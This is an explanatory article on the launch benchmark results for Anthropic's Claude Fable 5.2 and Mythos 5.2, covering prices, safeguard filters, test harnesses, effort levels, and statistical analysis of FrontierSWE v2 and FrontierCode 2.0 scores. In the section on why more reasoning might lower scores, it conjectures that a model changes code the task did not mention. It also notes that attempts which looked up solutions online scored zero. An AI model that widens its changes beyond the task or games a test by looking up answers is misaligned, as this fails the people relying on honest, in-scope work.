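# Launch benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

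## The two models and how Anthropic reported their scores

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are large language models that the American AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, which are filters that block or redirect certain requests. Fable 5.2 has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, which is why Anthropic is willing to offer it to the general public. Mythos 5.2 has looser filters and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic published test scores for both in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and in a system card, a technical document that reports the results of a model's capability and safety tests. The system card is 264 pages long, according to Aleinikov's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

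### Access and prices

In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that customers can use Fable through a paid Claude subscription, the coding tool Claude Code, or the developer platforms of Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An organisation that wants Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply to one of Anthropic's two verification programs. Sources differ slightly on Mythos's safeguards. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, writes that Mythos does not have Fable's safeguards, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive.

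When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead: Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Tests of Fable on tasks that trigger the filters therefore partly measure those older models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis notes the fallback in the title of its results page, *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Anthropic reports that the filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1, the previous version.

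Developers pay the same price per token for Fable and Mythos. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |

A job that reads a million new tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $16 on Fable 5.2, $20 on Fable 5.1 and $8 on Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper general-purpose model. The last column shows the price of rereading text the model has already processed. Fable and Opus cost the same for this, and long jobs involve a lot of it, so with equal token counts Fable would cost somewhat less than twice as much as Opus on those jobs. But token counts are seldom equal, and a model with a higher price per token can finish a job for less money by using fewer tokens.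 GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model in the comparison, costs $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, going by Franzen's statement that Fable's standard rates are 20% lower.

### The models in the comparison

The 5.2 release came at the end of five months of frequent model releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first pair numbered 5, is dated June 9. The 5.1 pair followed on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. GPT-6 Astra came next, and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28.

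Anthropic's launch table has a column each for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Unlike the other models, Carbon was available to few people. Google gave access first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and the model was still in limited release on November 9, when most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon. For Anthropic's customers, the most important comparison is with Opus 5.5, which the company recommends over Fable for most coding and office work.

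### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% in September with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring. The November table uses OSWorld 2.1, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

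Much of the launch table tests the model as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop with tools so it can carry out a task over many steps. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions, sets the time limit, and decides what to keep when the record of the work outgrows the model's memory. Scores from different harnesses are therefore not fully comparable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks done by typing commands, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code, while the public score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair says that earlier versions of this benchmark were very sensitive to time limits and computing resources, and that the new version is less so.

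Developers can also set how much a model reasons before and while it acts, which Anthropic calls the effort level. The settings are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher effort uses more tokens and costs more. It usually improves the score, though Aleinikov points to a coding test on which Fable 5.2 does worse at max than at xhigh. Anthropic tested the 5.1 models at max unless it noted otherwise, and averaged the results over five trials.

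That average, called mean@5, is the mean score over five separate attempts at each task. A model that solves a task in two of five attempts earns 0.4 for it, whereas a best-of-five rule would give it full marks. Mean@5 therefore rewards reliability, and it also reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky run.

Some work has no single right answer to check against. A financial memo is an example. One way to grade it is by a rubric score, the share of a written list of requirements that the piece of work meets. The other common way is to show a judge two models' work on the same task, ask which is better, and turn many such verdicts into an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning:

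expected win share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half their comparisons. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of them, and a 400-point lead to 91%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 had 1694 points in September, Opus 5 had 1685 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1502. By the formula, Fable 5.1 should beat GPT-5.6 Sol about three times in four and Opus 5 about 51% of the time. Rubric scores and a judge's preferences can also differ for the same work, since a memo may meet every criterion in the rubric and still read worse than its rival.

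### What is in the launch table

The table covers fourteen benchmarks in fifteen rows of figures, or score lines, because AA-Briefcase has both a rubric score and an Elo score. Franzen, Digital Matters, Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) and Vonk (2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*) together discuss the eleven benchmarks below in their accounts of the launch. The right-hand column shows who most likely ran Anthropic's model through each test.

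| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write a code change good enough to merge into a real open-source project | Probably Anthropic, on a test by the company Cognition |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Complete very long engineering and research projects | Proximal, the test's maker, if it followed its practice with 5.1 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | Probably Anthropic |
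| OSWorld 2.1 | Operate a computer | Probably Anthropic |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver projects of the kind that clients hire freelancers for | Uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions, with tools to help | Probably Anthropic |
| Chartography, no tools | Read charts, without tools to help | Probably Anthropic |
| AA-Briefcase | Do office work, graded by rubric and by comparison | Probably Artificial Analysis, at least for the Elo score |
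| RoboDojo | Control a simulated two-arm robot from camera images | Probably Anthropic, with rivals on the same harness |
| CyScenarioBench | Work through cybersecurity scenarios | Separate runs by the laboratories, on different tasks |
| Protein design | Design proteins | Anthropic or a partner |

Vonk writes that all the measurements in the table are Anthropic's own. Digital Matters uses the more careful phrase "vendor-reported", which does not specify who did the measuring, and Franzen stresses that many of the benchmarks come from third parties. These descriptions are easy to confuse because different organisations may write a test, run it and publish the result.

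The 5.1 system card is the best guide to which evaluations Anthropic runs itself. It says the company ran most of them in-house. FrontierSWE v2 was an exception. Proximal ran every model in its own harness, at maximum effort, with five trials per task. Unless the arrangement changed in ten weeks, Vonk's description is wrong for that row. It is probably wrong for the Elo row too, because Elo ratings require all the models to be in one pool of comparisons, and Artificial Analysis maintains that pool. Anthropic seems more likely to have run FrontierCode itself. The company describes testing Fable 5.1 with an extra instruction to keep its changes short, then reporting the score without that instruction, which only the party running the test could do. It is unclear who ran the Remote Labor Index, because finished freelance work needs human judges, and the makers of such a test have them.

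Anthropic says in the same card that it generally takes rival models' scores from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. A row in the table can therefore combine scores from three laboratories. The RoboDojo comparison is better controlled, because the other general-purpose models that Anthropic compares Fable with ran on the same harness. On CyScenarioBench, however, the laboratories used different tasks, and the OpenAI model is GPT-6 Cyber rather than Astra, as Franzen notes from the 5.2 system card.

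A public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers two of the models that Anthropic tested in-house. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's testing and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. The differences are small and point in opposite directions, so Anthropic's testing did not consistently favor its own models here. However, this is only one benchmark, and both sides used Claude Code as the harness. A rival's score from a different harness or effort level could be off by more.

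### Empty cells and borrowed scores

Seven rows, about half of the table, have a dash in place of a score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic mostly copies its rivals' published figures, and there were none to copy for these rows. Its 5.1 card has the same kind of gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. Carbon was also harder to test because hardly anyone outside Google had access to it. A dash does not count as a loss for the missing model, but it makes the row easier for the other models to win.

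In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the figure in the Fable column belongs to Mythos 5.2, and Vonk points out that the table lists Opus 5.5 beside it "without safeguards". This fairly compares what the two models can do, but it does not show what an ordinary subscriber gets, since Fable's filters would pass many of these requests to an older model. Even a vetted Mythos customer may get slightly less than the score implies. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in testing, but the version it gave customers had relaxed ones.

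For the remaining rows, Anthropic tested with safeguards on and at each model's highest effort unless it marked otherwise, according to the note that Digital Matters cites. The filters can lower scores even on tests that aren't specifically about security or biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the underlying model is the same. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the five-point gap. If the new filters block less than half as many requests, some of Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 in a given row could come from the filters rather than the model, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

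### The overall tally

Franzen counts one of the two 5.2 models as leading on 13 of the 15 score lines. The exceptions are AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads, and the Elo score on AA-Briefcase, where Opus 5.5 does. Vonk, working from the same table, puts Fable 5.2 first on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The totals differ because Vonk treats AA-Briefcase as one benchmark and credits it to Fable based on the rubric score. Without that credit, since the two AA-Briefcase scores have different leaders, the count would be 12 of 14.

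Both counts also include the Mythos rows as leads for Fable's side. There are at least two, one in cybersecurity and one in biology, so Fable, the model available to the public, leads on at most eleven rows.

The tally also depends on which tests Anthropic put in the table. The capabilities chapter of the 5.1 system card covers more than thirty, and a launch table has room for far fewer. Mowshowitz mentions another benchmark, a test of professional tasks called GDPval-AA, on which Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2. It cannot be among the table's fifteen lines, because Franzen's two exceptions are the only lines that the 5.2 models do not lead.

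## FrontierSWE v2: software projects that take many hours

FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark from Proximal, tests whether a model can carry out a large software or research project on its own in up to 20 hours. Franzen reports that in the launch table Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. This is probably one of the fairer comparisons in the table, because Proximal tests models with the same software and at their highest effort setting. But the benchmark has only 34 tasks, so Fable's 4.4-point lead over Astra could easily come from Proximal's choice of tasks.

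### Tasks and scoring

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *FrontierSWE (v2)* that the benchmark's tasks cover implementation, performance engineering (making programs run faster), scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. In one task, the model has to rewrite git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, in the programming language Zig. Another task, which Anthropic mentions in the 5.1 system card, is to translate Quantum Espresso, a large package that physicists use to simulate materials at the atomic level, from Fortran to the newer language Rust. Both tasks have an existing program to imitate.

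Other tasks have no finished product to copy. The model may have to decode speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity, train a system that forecasts the weather, or train a language model further to play a puzzle game. In these tasks, the model has to choose which approaches to try, and a bad choice can waste hours.

Proximal gives every attempt a score from 0 to 100%, and the headline figure is a mean@5:

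benchmark score = average over 34 tasks of (average score over 5 attempts)

Testing one model therefore takes 170 attempts and up to 3,400 hours of agent time. Proximal's leaderboard also lists the best and worst of the five attempts, scores by type of task, and the average cost and duration.

Attempts can earn partial credit, so Fable 5.2's score of 69.9% does not mean that it completes seven projects in ten. Fable 5.1 failed outright in only 5% of its attempts, yet its average was 57%. If every attempt simply passed or failed, its average would have been 95%, so most of its attempts must have achieved part of what the task asked for.

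The practical value of a partial score also depends on the task. A translation of Quantum Espresso that lacks a third of its functions may be useless to a physicist who needs those functions, but a weather model that scores below the maximum could still make good forecasts.

### What changed from the first version

The first version was very hard for the models of its time. Its tasks included optimising compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, and training models for protein prediction. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them, according to *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* by Prime Intellect, which hosts the hub, a public collection of AI tasks.

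That version ranked models by a measure called dominance, which appears to be the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* lists the dominance of eleven models from before Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 first at 83%, GPT-5.5 second at 79% and Qwen3.6-Plus last at 24%. The eleven figures average 50%, which fits this reading of dominance because each win for one model is a loss for another.

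A model's dominance depends on which other models are in the ranking. If a model beats all ten of its rivals on every task, its dominance is 100%. If a stronger model then joins and beats it every time, its dominance falls to 91%, even though its own work hasn't changed. Dominance also doesn't measure how much of a task the model completed, so a model can fail most tasks and still have a high dominance if its rivals do worse.

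Fable 5 then took first place and fully solved some of the tasks. A task can't be used to rank the best models once they all get full marks on it. Version 2, from September 2026, was much harder for Fable 5, which scored 48%. A model's mean score on version 2 also stays the same when new models join the leaderboard. Percentages from the two versions measure different things, so Opus 4.8's 83% on the old version does not place it above Fable 5.2.

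### The scores

Franzen gives the top three scores below, and Anthropic published the other four in September.

| Model | Score on FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 5.2's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 8.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | about 13 |
| Opus 5 | 52% | about 18 |
| Fable 5 | 48% | about 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | about 38 |

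Anthropic's Fable models gained about 22 points from June to November. OpenAI improved faster. GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's entry in the September comparison. Astra also beat Fable 5.1 by more than 8 points, so without the 5.2 release the Fable line would be behind both Astra and Carbon on this benchmark.

If Opus 5.5 has a score in this row, it must be below 69.9%, because the 5.2 models lead every line of the launch table except the two that Franzen names. The size of the gap is unclear, but it matters to customers choosing between Fable and the cheaper Opus.

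A different coding test suggests that Opus 5.5 may be closer to Fable 5.2 than Fable 5.1 was. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for real open-source projects. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Fable 5.1 46.5%. If Opus 5.5 also beats Fable 5.1 on FrontierSWE, it trails Fable 5.2 there by less than 13 points. But the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks are much smaller, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code. Fable 5.1 did particularly well on the FrontierSWE tasks that required many hours of sustained work, so Opus 5.5's lead on shorter tasks may not carry over to long ones.

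### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

Proximal probably ran the Fable 5.2 evaluation itself, as it did for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI says Proximal runs every model on the leaderboard itself, using its own minimal harness, "proximus".

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon probably come from the same procedure, since Anthropic often takes rivals' figures from public leaderboards. If so, all three models had the same harness, time limit and number of attempts. The comparison would then be better matched than the one on FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable ran at xhigh effort and Carbon at medium. Carbon's figure is the least certain of the three. The model is still in limited release, so either Google gave Proximal early access or Google ran the test itself.

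Even under identical rules, each company defines "maximum effort" for its own models. One model at its maximum may use far more tokens than another, and the benchmark score is not adjusted for the cost.

The time limit also favors faster models. The strongest models often work for close to the full 20 hours, and Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 can therefore do more work before the limit, though this helps less when the agent spends much of its time waiting for a program to compile or a model to train. Some of the 13-point gain over Fable 5.1 may come from speed. That part of the gain would still help a customer with a deadline, but it would not show that the model makes better engineering decisions.

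### How much a 4.4-point lead means

FrontierSWE v2 has 34 tasks, so getting full marks instead of zero on one task raises a model's average by 2.9 points. Fable's lead over Astra is one and a half times that, so two projects that happened to suit Fable could account for all of it.

Anthropic's September report gives no error bars for FrontierSWE, but an illustrative example can show roughly how large they might be. Suppose a model's task scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error, which is how far the average would typically move if Proximal had picked 34 other tasks of the same kind, is then:

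standard error = 30 / √34 ≈ 5.1 points

If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(5.1² + 5.1²), or about 7.2 points. Fable's 4.4-point lead is well within that. The 95% range for the true difference runs from Astra being 10 points better to Fable being 19 points better.

The assumed standard deviation of 30 points is realistic for tests of this kind. Anthropic published standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, which implies that task scores have a standard deviation of about 29 to 38 points. Anthropic found that a given model solves two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The spread on FrontierSWE could be somewhat smaller because partial credit produces more scores in the middle.

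However, the calculation above is too pessimistic, because both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose Fable scores 90 on an easy task and 20 on a hard one, while Astra scores 85 and 15. Each model's scores vary enormously, but Fable is ahead by exactly 5 points both times. Comparing the models task by task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. What matters then is how much the gap between the models varies, as these further illustrative figures show:

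| Standard deviation of the task-by-task gap | Standard error of the lead | 95% range for a 4.4-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 42 points (scores unrelated) | 7.3 | −10 to +19 |
| 20 points | 3.4 | −2 to +11 |
| 10 points | 1.7 | +1 to +8 |

The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the standard deviation of the gap were about 13 points or less. That would require the two models to do well and badly on nearly the same tasks.

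Anthropic gave one task-by-task result for Fable 5.1. It led on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a score, so it beat Opus 5 on at least 22 of them, although its average was only 5 points higher. If two models were equally good, a particular one would win 22 or more of 33 tasks about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.1 was better than Opus 5, and much better evidence than the averages alone. The same count for Fable 5.2 and Astra would be more informative than the 4.4-point difference in their averages.

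In the September data, Fable 5.1 failed outright in 5% of attempts and Opus 5 in 6%. That difference is about two attempts in 170, which is too small to matter. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is larger, with a median task score of 56% for Fable 5.1 and 41% for Fable 5.

Running every task five times helps show how the models compare on these 34 tasks, but Proximal would need more tasks to show how they would do on long software projects in general. Reruns of similar benchmarks suggest that Fable 5.2 would probably stay ahead of Astra if Proximal repeated the test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 differed from those on the public leaderboard by 1.0 and 3.3 points, slightly more than on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

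Even 100 tasks may be too few to separate models this close together. In Pigott's 100-task test, the 3.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant, although each model attempted every task five times in the same harness. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks, so if its scores vary as much, the uncertainty is about 1.7 times as large. A 6-point gap would then not be statistically significant either, and Fable's lead over Astra is smaller than that.

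Fable 5.2's other leads are more secure. If the task-by-task gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 8.7-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-point lead over Fable 5.1 would be nearly four standard errors, and would remain significant even if the gap varied almost twice as much.

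## FrontierCode 2.0: scores, reasoning effort and cost

Fable 5.2 has a wider lead on FrontierCode 2.0, where the tasks are smaller but the code has to be good enough to merge. Franzen reports that it scored 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic also published the average cost per task at several effort levels, and Fable scored lower at its most expensive setting than at the next most expensive one.

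### How Cognition grades a patch

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with more than 20 developers who maintain well-known open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the grading for version 1.0, which version 2.0 mostly keeps.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone in a container (an isolated computing environment). It starts with a copy of one project's code, a description of one problem to fix, and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. The description is deliberately short, so the agent has to work out from the existing code what the maintainers would want. It then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code).

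The grading software then does the following:

- It runs tests that the agent never saw, to find out whether the fix works.
- It builds the project and runs the project's own formatting checks.
- It runs the agent's tests on the original, unfixed code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the bug.
- It checks which files the patch touches and how many lines it changes.
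- It has a language model review the style and design of the code against written criteria.

Hidden tests can fail a correct patch, for example because it uses a different function name from the one in the tests. Cognition therefore has a language model adapt some of the tests to the agent's code before running them.

Each requirement is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch, such as a wrong result or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers are matters like readability. The score for one attempt is:

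score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of all requirements that it meets

A patch that clears every blocker and meets requirements worth 80% of the total weight scores 80%. Failing one blocker reduces the score to zero, even if the patch meets requirements worth 95% of the weight.

Lu and colleagues give an example of how strict this can be. In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user would see the same text, but if a maintainer later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Using the function for the whole message was a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed the task.

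The maintainers wrote the criteria beforehand and do not read the patches that the models submit, so a good solution that they did not foresee could fail. To make this less likely, each task's author writes a valid alternative solution and checks that it passes. The author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them.

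### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition released version 2.0 on October 27, 2026, less than two weeks before Fable 5.2. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says the tasks come from 55% more projects and now include security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. Cognition also added requirements for thoroughness. If a task's description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both.

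Each task also has 43% more blockers, which has a large effect because failing any one of them brings the score to zero. A model with a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, would clear all ten blockers on a task 60% of the time. With fourteen blockers, work of the same quality would succeed only 49% of the time.

FrontierCode 1.1 scores can't be converted to 2.0 scores, because different models' scores fell by very different amounts between the versions. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, widening the gap between them from about 3 points to about 19.

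*Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on version 1.1. Fable 5.2's 49.1% is lower, but it is on version 2.0, where Fable 5.1 must score below 49.1% because Fable 5.2 leads this row of the launch table. Fable 5.1's old score is little help in estimating its new one, because it was between those of SWE-2 and Astra, which are now far apart.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent and trains a model, SWE-2, that competes with Anthropic's. But the new version of the benchmark lowered SWE-2's score more than most rivals' scores, so there is no sign that Cognition designed it to favor its own model.

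### The scores and the mismatch in effort

| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Effort level | Fable 5.2's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | xhigh | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | its best, apparently max | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | its best | 6.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | medium | 8.0 |

Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and publishes the score from the best level. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra in the table follow this rule. Astra's score in Anthropic's launch table is the same as the one Cognition published in October, so Anthropic probably copied it. Fable's 49.1% also comes from its best level, so the comparison with Astra is reasonably fair, although the harnesses may differ. Cognition's leaderboard for version 1.1 included runs in Claude Code, Codex, Devin and a small research harness.

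Carbon's 41.1% is harder to interpret, because its best score could be well above that if Google or Cognition tested it only at medium effort. Fable 5.2 gained about 4 points from high to xhigh. On the 50 hardest tasks of an earlier version of FrontierCode, the Fable 5 family rose from 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max (Digital Applied, 2026), an average of almost 5 points per level. If Carbon improved at the same rate, two more levels would bring it to about 51%, slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

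However, medium may already be Carbon's best level. If the figure follows Cognition's usual rule, Carbon was also tested at the other levels and scored no higher. In that case, Fable's 8-point lead would fairly reflect the difference between the two models at their best, despite the mismatch in level names. Since each company defines its own effort levels, comparing models at equal cost per task would be more informative than comparing them at settings with the same name.

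Fable's smallest lead is 3.6 points, over Opus 5.5. A gap of that size was not statistically significant in Pigott's 100-task test. The main set in FrontierCode 1.1 also had 100 tasks, and if version 2.0 has about as many, chance could explain Fable's lead over Opus 5.5. The 6.3-point lead over Astra is more convincing but not conclusive. If the gap between Fable and Astra has a standard deviation of 30 points across about 100 tasks, the lead is just over two standard errors.

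### What each effort level costs

Cognition defines cost as the average spent per attempt at list prices, including public discounts. The costs below come from Franzen and Aleinikov. Franzen describes Fable's score at high effort as nearly identical to Opus 5.5's, which puts Fable at about 45%.

| Model and effort level | Score | Cost per attempt | Maximum cost per passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
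| Fable 5.2, high | about 45% | $6.72 | about $15 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 | $29 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 | $98 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 | $28 |

The last column is the cost divided by the score. A passing patch earns at most 100% and a failing one earns nothing, so the pass rate is at least as high as the score. The cost per passing patch is therefore no higher than the figure shown.

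At high effort, Fable does about as well as Opus 5.5 at max effort for 52% of the cost ($6.72 / $12.82). Moving Fable from high to xhigh adds $7.47 per attempt and about 4 points. Over 100 tasks, that is $747 more for the equivalent of about four more perfect patches, or nearly $200 each. That could be worthwhile if an engineer would otherwise spend several hours on the fix.

Another option is to run Fable twice at high effort, which costs $13.44, slightly less than one attempt at xhigh. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of passing, at least one of the two would pass 70% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. The customer would also need a reliable way to identify the correct patch.

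Fable at xhigh costs 11% more than Opus 5.5 at max and scores 3.6 points higher, so a customer who already runs Opus at max has good reason to try Fable. But max may be poor value for Opus too, because a lower setting could score almost as well for much less money. That would fit Anthropic's advice to use Opus for most coding. A proper comparison of the two models would require the cost and score of Opus at every effort level.

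How well cheaper models compare can also depend on the difficulty of the test. SWE-2 came within one point of Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 and cost 64% less, but on version 2.0 it scores less than half as much as Fable 5.2. A company whose coding work resembles the older, easier tasks might save a lot of money with a model like SWE-2, while a company with harder work would have to reject more of the model's patches.

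### How a model with a higher token price can cost less

Fable can make up for its doubled token price by finishing in fewer steps. At each step, the agent reads the record of everything it has done so far, then adds to it. If every step adds 4,000 tokens to the record, the total amount of rereading over n steps is:

tokens reread = 4,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2

Halving the number of steps therefore reduces the rereading by about three quarters. The price of rereading is the same on both models, so Fable's rereading cost falls by the same proportion. The example below uses invented numbers. It assumes that Opus needs 100 steps and Fable 50, with 3,000 tokens of output and 1,000 of new input per step, and it leaves out the surcharge for storing text.

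| | Opus 5.5, 100 steps | Fable 5.2, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 300,000 tokens, $6.00 | 150,000 tokens, $6.00 |
| New input | 100,000 tokens, $0.40 | 50,000 tokens, $0.40 |
| Rereading | 19.8 million tokens, $3.96 | 4.9 million tokens, $0.98 |
| Total | $10.36 | $7.38 |

Fable's higher price and lower token use cancel out exactly for output and new input. The whole saving of 29% comes from rereading less.

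The saving on FrontierCode was larger, at 48%. If the two models divided their spending among the three kinds of token in similar proportions, Fable at high effort used between a quarter and a half as many tokens as Opus at max. The difference in effort probably accounts for much of this. When both models run at max, Fable costs 3.5 times as much as Opus ($44.70 against $12.82) and scores almost the same. Its token prices are at most twice as high, so it must also use more tokens. The saving therefore depends on the effort setting, and a customer who defaults to max would pay far more. Max is expensive on other work too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task across its own set of tests.

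### Why more reasoning might lower the score

Going from xhigh to max adds $30.51 to the cost of an attempt and lowers the score by 3.4 points. Part or all of the drop could be chance. Suppose there are 100 tasks with five attempts each, and scores on the same task vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of each average is then 30 / √500, or about 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.9. If the two settings were equally good, a gap of 3.4 points or more would appear about 7% of the time. The probability is higher here because xhigh is the best of several levels, so chance probably raised its score. Even if the settings are equally good, max costs three times as much.

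Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* suggests why the gains from extra effort would run out. It recommends higher effort when the model has skipped a file, failed to run the tests or given up partway through. If the model had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, the guide recommends a more capable model instead. Many of FrontierCode's thoroughness requirements concern the kind of omission that more effort should fix, but once the model has read every relevant file and run every test, it may gain little by continuing.

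This would explain a plateau but not a decline. The explanations below for the decline are conjecture, since neither Anthropic nor Cognition has shown that any of them is correct.

The most plausible explanation is that the model does too much. With more time to reason, it may notice other things to improve and change code that the task didn't mention. FrontierCode checks the size and scope of a patch, and those checks can be blockers, so a correct fix that includes unnecessary cleanup could score zero. Anthropic tried telling Fable 5.1 to keep its changes short, which suggests that the company saw oversized patches as a possible problem. If this explanation is right, patches at max should be longer than at xhigh and fail the scope checks more often.

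Long attempts also have more opportunities to go wrong. When the harness shortens the record of the work, it may drop a detail that the model needs later. Version 2.0 includes security patches, and a longer attempt at one is more likely to trigger Fable's cybersecurity filter, which hands part of the job to an older model. In version 1.1, Cognition also gave zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution online. If that rule still applies, a model that searches for longer is more likely to break it.

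Training could also matter. Cognition trained SWE-2 at all its effort levels in a single run, which shows that developers can train a model for each setting. If Anthropic trained Fable less at max effort on tasks like these, the model might use its extra reasoning poorly.

The pattern does not hold for every model or test. The Fable 5 family kept improving up to max effort on the hardest tasks of the earlier FrontierCode. But Fable 5 did best at high effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic first attributed that result to max effort and corrected the error two days later. Because the best setting varies, Aleinikov advises developers to start at high effort rather than max when testing Fable 5.2 on their own work.

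## Reasoning, vision and robot control

Among the benchmarks in the launch table that are scored in percentages, Fable 5.2's largest gain over Fable 5.1 is in robotics. On RoboDojo, in which the model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. The second-largest gain is in reading charts, where Fable 5.2 has caught up with competing models from OpenAI and Google but not passed them.

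### The scores

Anthropic published the scores below in its launch table.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 57.2% | – |
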